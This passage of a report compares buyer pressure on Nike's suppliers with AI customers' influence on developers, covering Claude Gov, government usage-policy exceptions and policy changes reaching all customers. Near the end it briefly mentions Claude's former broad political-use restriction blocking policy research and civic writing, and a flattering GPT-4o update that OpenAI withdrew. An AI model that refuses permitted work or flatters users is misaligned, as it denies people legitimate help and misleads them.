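Another result does suggest a spillover. Factories that made only Nike products scored about nine points lower than those that made very few Nike products, after the researchers accounted for differences such as size and industry. The gap halved when they also accounted for region. The researchers suggest that several brands checking the same factory may reinforce each other, and compliance managers told them that brands did share information. But the gap could also arise because well-run factories attract more brands.

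*Does Compliance Pay?* (Distelhorst and Locke, 2018), a later study, found that retailers do reward better conditions. It used records from a company that connects retailers with factories, audits the factories and shows the results to potential buyers. The data covered more than 2,000 factories in 36 countries from 2009 to 2012. When a factory began to comply with the company's code, its orders rose by an average of 4%, with a margin of error from 1% to 7%. Most of the effect came from the clothing industry, which activists had campaigned about for decades.

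But the reward for a factory with $1 million in orders would be only about $40,000 in added sales, and the profit on those sales might not cover higher wages or safer equipment. In the main sample, factories met the standard in only 28% of the yearly observations. Locke came to see brands' codes as insufficient and wanted governments to do more, according to The Journalist's Resource (2014).

In most ways, AI customers have less power over developers than Nike had over its suppliers. Nike had about 90 compliance staff and could send them into a factory, whereas a hospital can't inspect how OpenAI trains a model. Nike was also much bigger than most of its suppliers, while leading developers are much bigger than most of their customers. But a factory has to pay for higher wages every month, whereas a developer that has trained a safer model can often supply it to another customer at little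 extra cost.

### AI versions and terms for one group of customers

Anthropic announced new Claude Gov models in June 2025 that could run on top secret systems, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). OpenAI had already released ChatGPT Gov, a specialized version of its chatbot, FedScoop reports.

Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* explains that the company used feedback from government customers to build these models, which "refuse less" when they handle classified information. Only people working in classified environments can use them. Anthropic also said the models went through the same safety testing as its other models.

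Claude Gov is good evidence that government customers can get a developer to change how a model behaves, and that the change can be kept out of the models other customers use. Anthropic made it for customers who brought in very little of its revenue, so a separate version must be affordable, at least for a company that hopes to sell more to governments later.

One safety advantage of separation is that ordinary users didn't get a model with looser rules for classified material, which they had no legitimate reason to need. But a developer could just as easily limit an extra safeguard to one customer's version. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, for its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialized models don't fully fit it. So neither private nor government customers can assume that the other's version behaves like their own.

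Some of the differences exist only in contracts. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) says the company may adapt its usage restrictions for carefully selected government customers. For example, it might allow foreign intelligence analysis while keeping its bans on weapons design and domestic surveillance. Before agreeing, Anthropic considers the agency's legal powers, the safeguards against misuse, and whether the agency has independent oversight.

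The published page limits these exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a category in Anthropic's safety policy for less dangerous models. The Pentagon's terms went further and also allowed offensive cyber operations. Other customers can't tell from a public policy what a developer has agreed to with one large buyer.

A contract change can also be so minor that no private customer would notice it. Under Anthropic's terms for US federal buyers, a federal customer has to follow only federal law when it carries out its duties in the data processing agreement, but it must still comply with the usage policy.

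### Changes that reached every customer

In 2025 Anthropic relaxed its broad restriction on political uses of Claude after users said it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* replaced the restriction for all customers with narrower bans on deceiving voters, disrupting democratic processes and targeting voters or campaigns.

Users very likely influenced the change, since their complaints came before it and Anthropic reversed a rule it had defended, but the evidence is Anthropic's own account of its reasons. The change loosened the rules, but that isn't necessarily less safe, since the new policy still prohibits the uses most likely to do harm.

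OpenAI's two reversals over GPT-4o show that the same developer can make a change for all customers or only for some. It withdrew the flattering update for everyone, but after later retiring the model, it brought it back only for paying subscribers. In both cases many users complained at once, so neither shows one buyer's demand spreading to other customers.

Government testing may be a better way to spread safety improvements to other customers. If CAISI finds a flaw in an unreleased model and the developer fixes it in training, private customers get the corrected model too. But these tests are voluntary, so they aren't a buyer's requirement.

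Export restrictions led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, but the Commerce Department imposed the restrictions as a regulator, not as a buyer.
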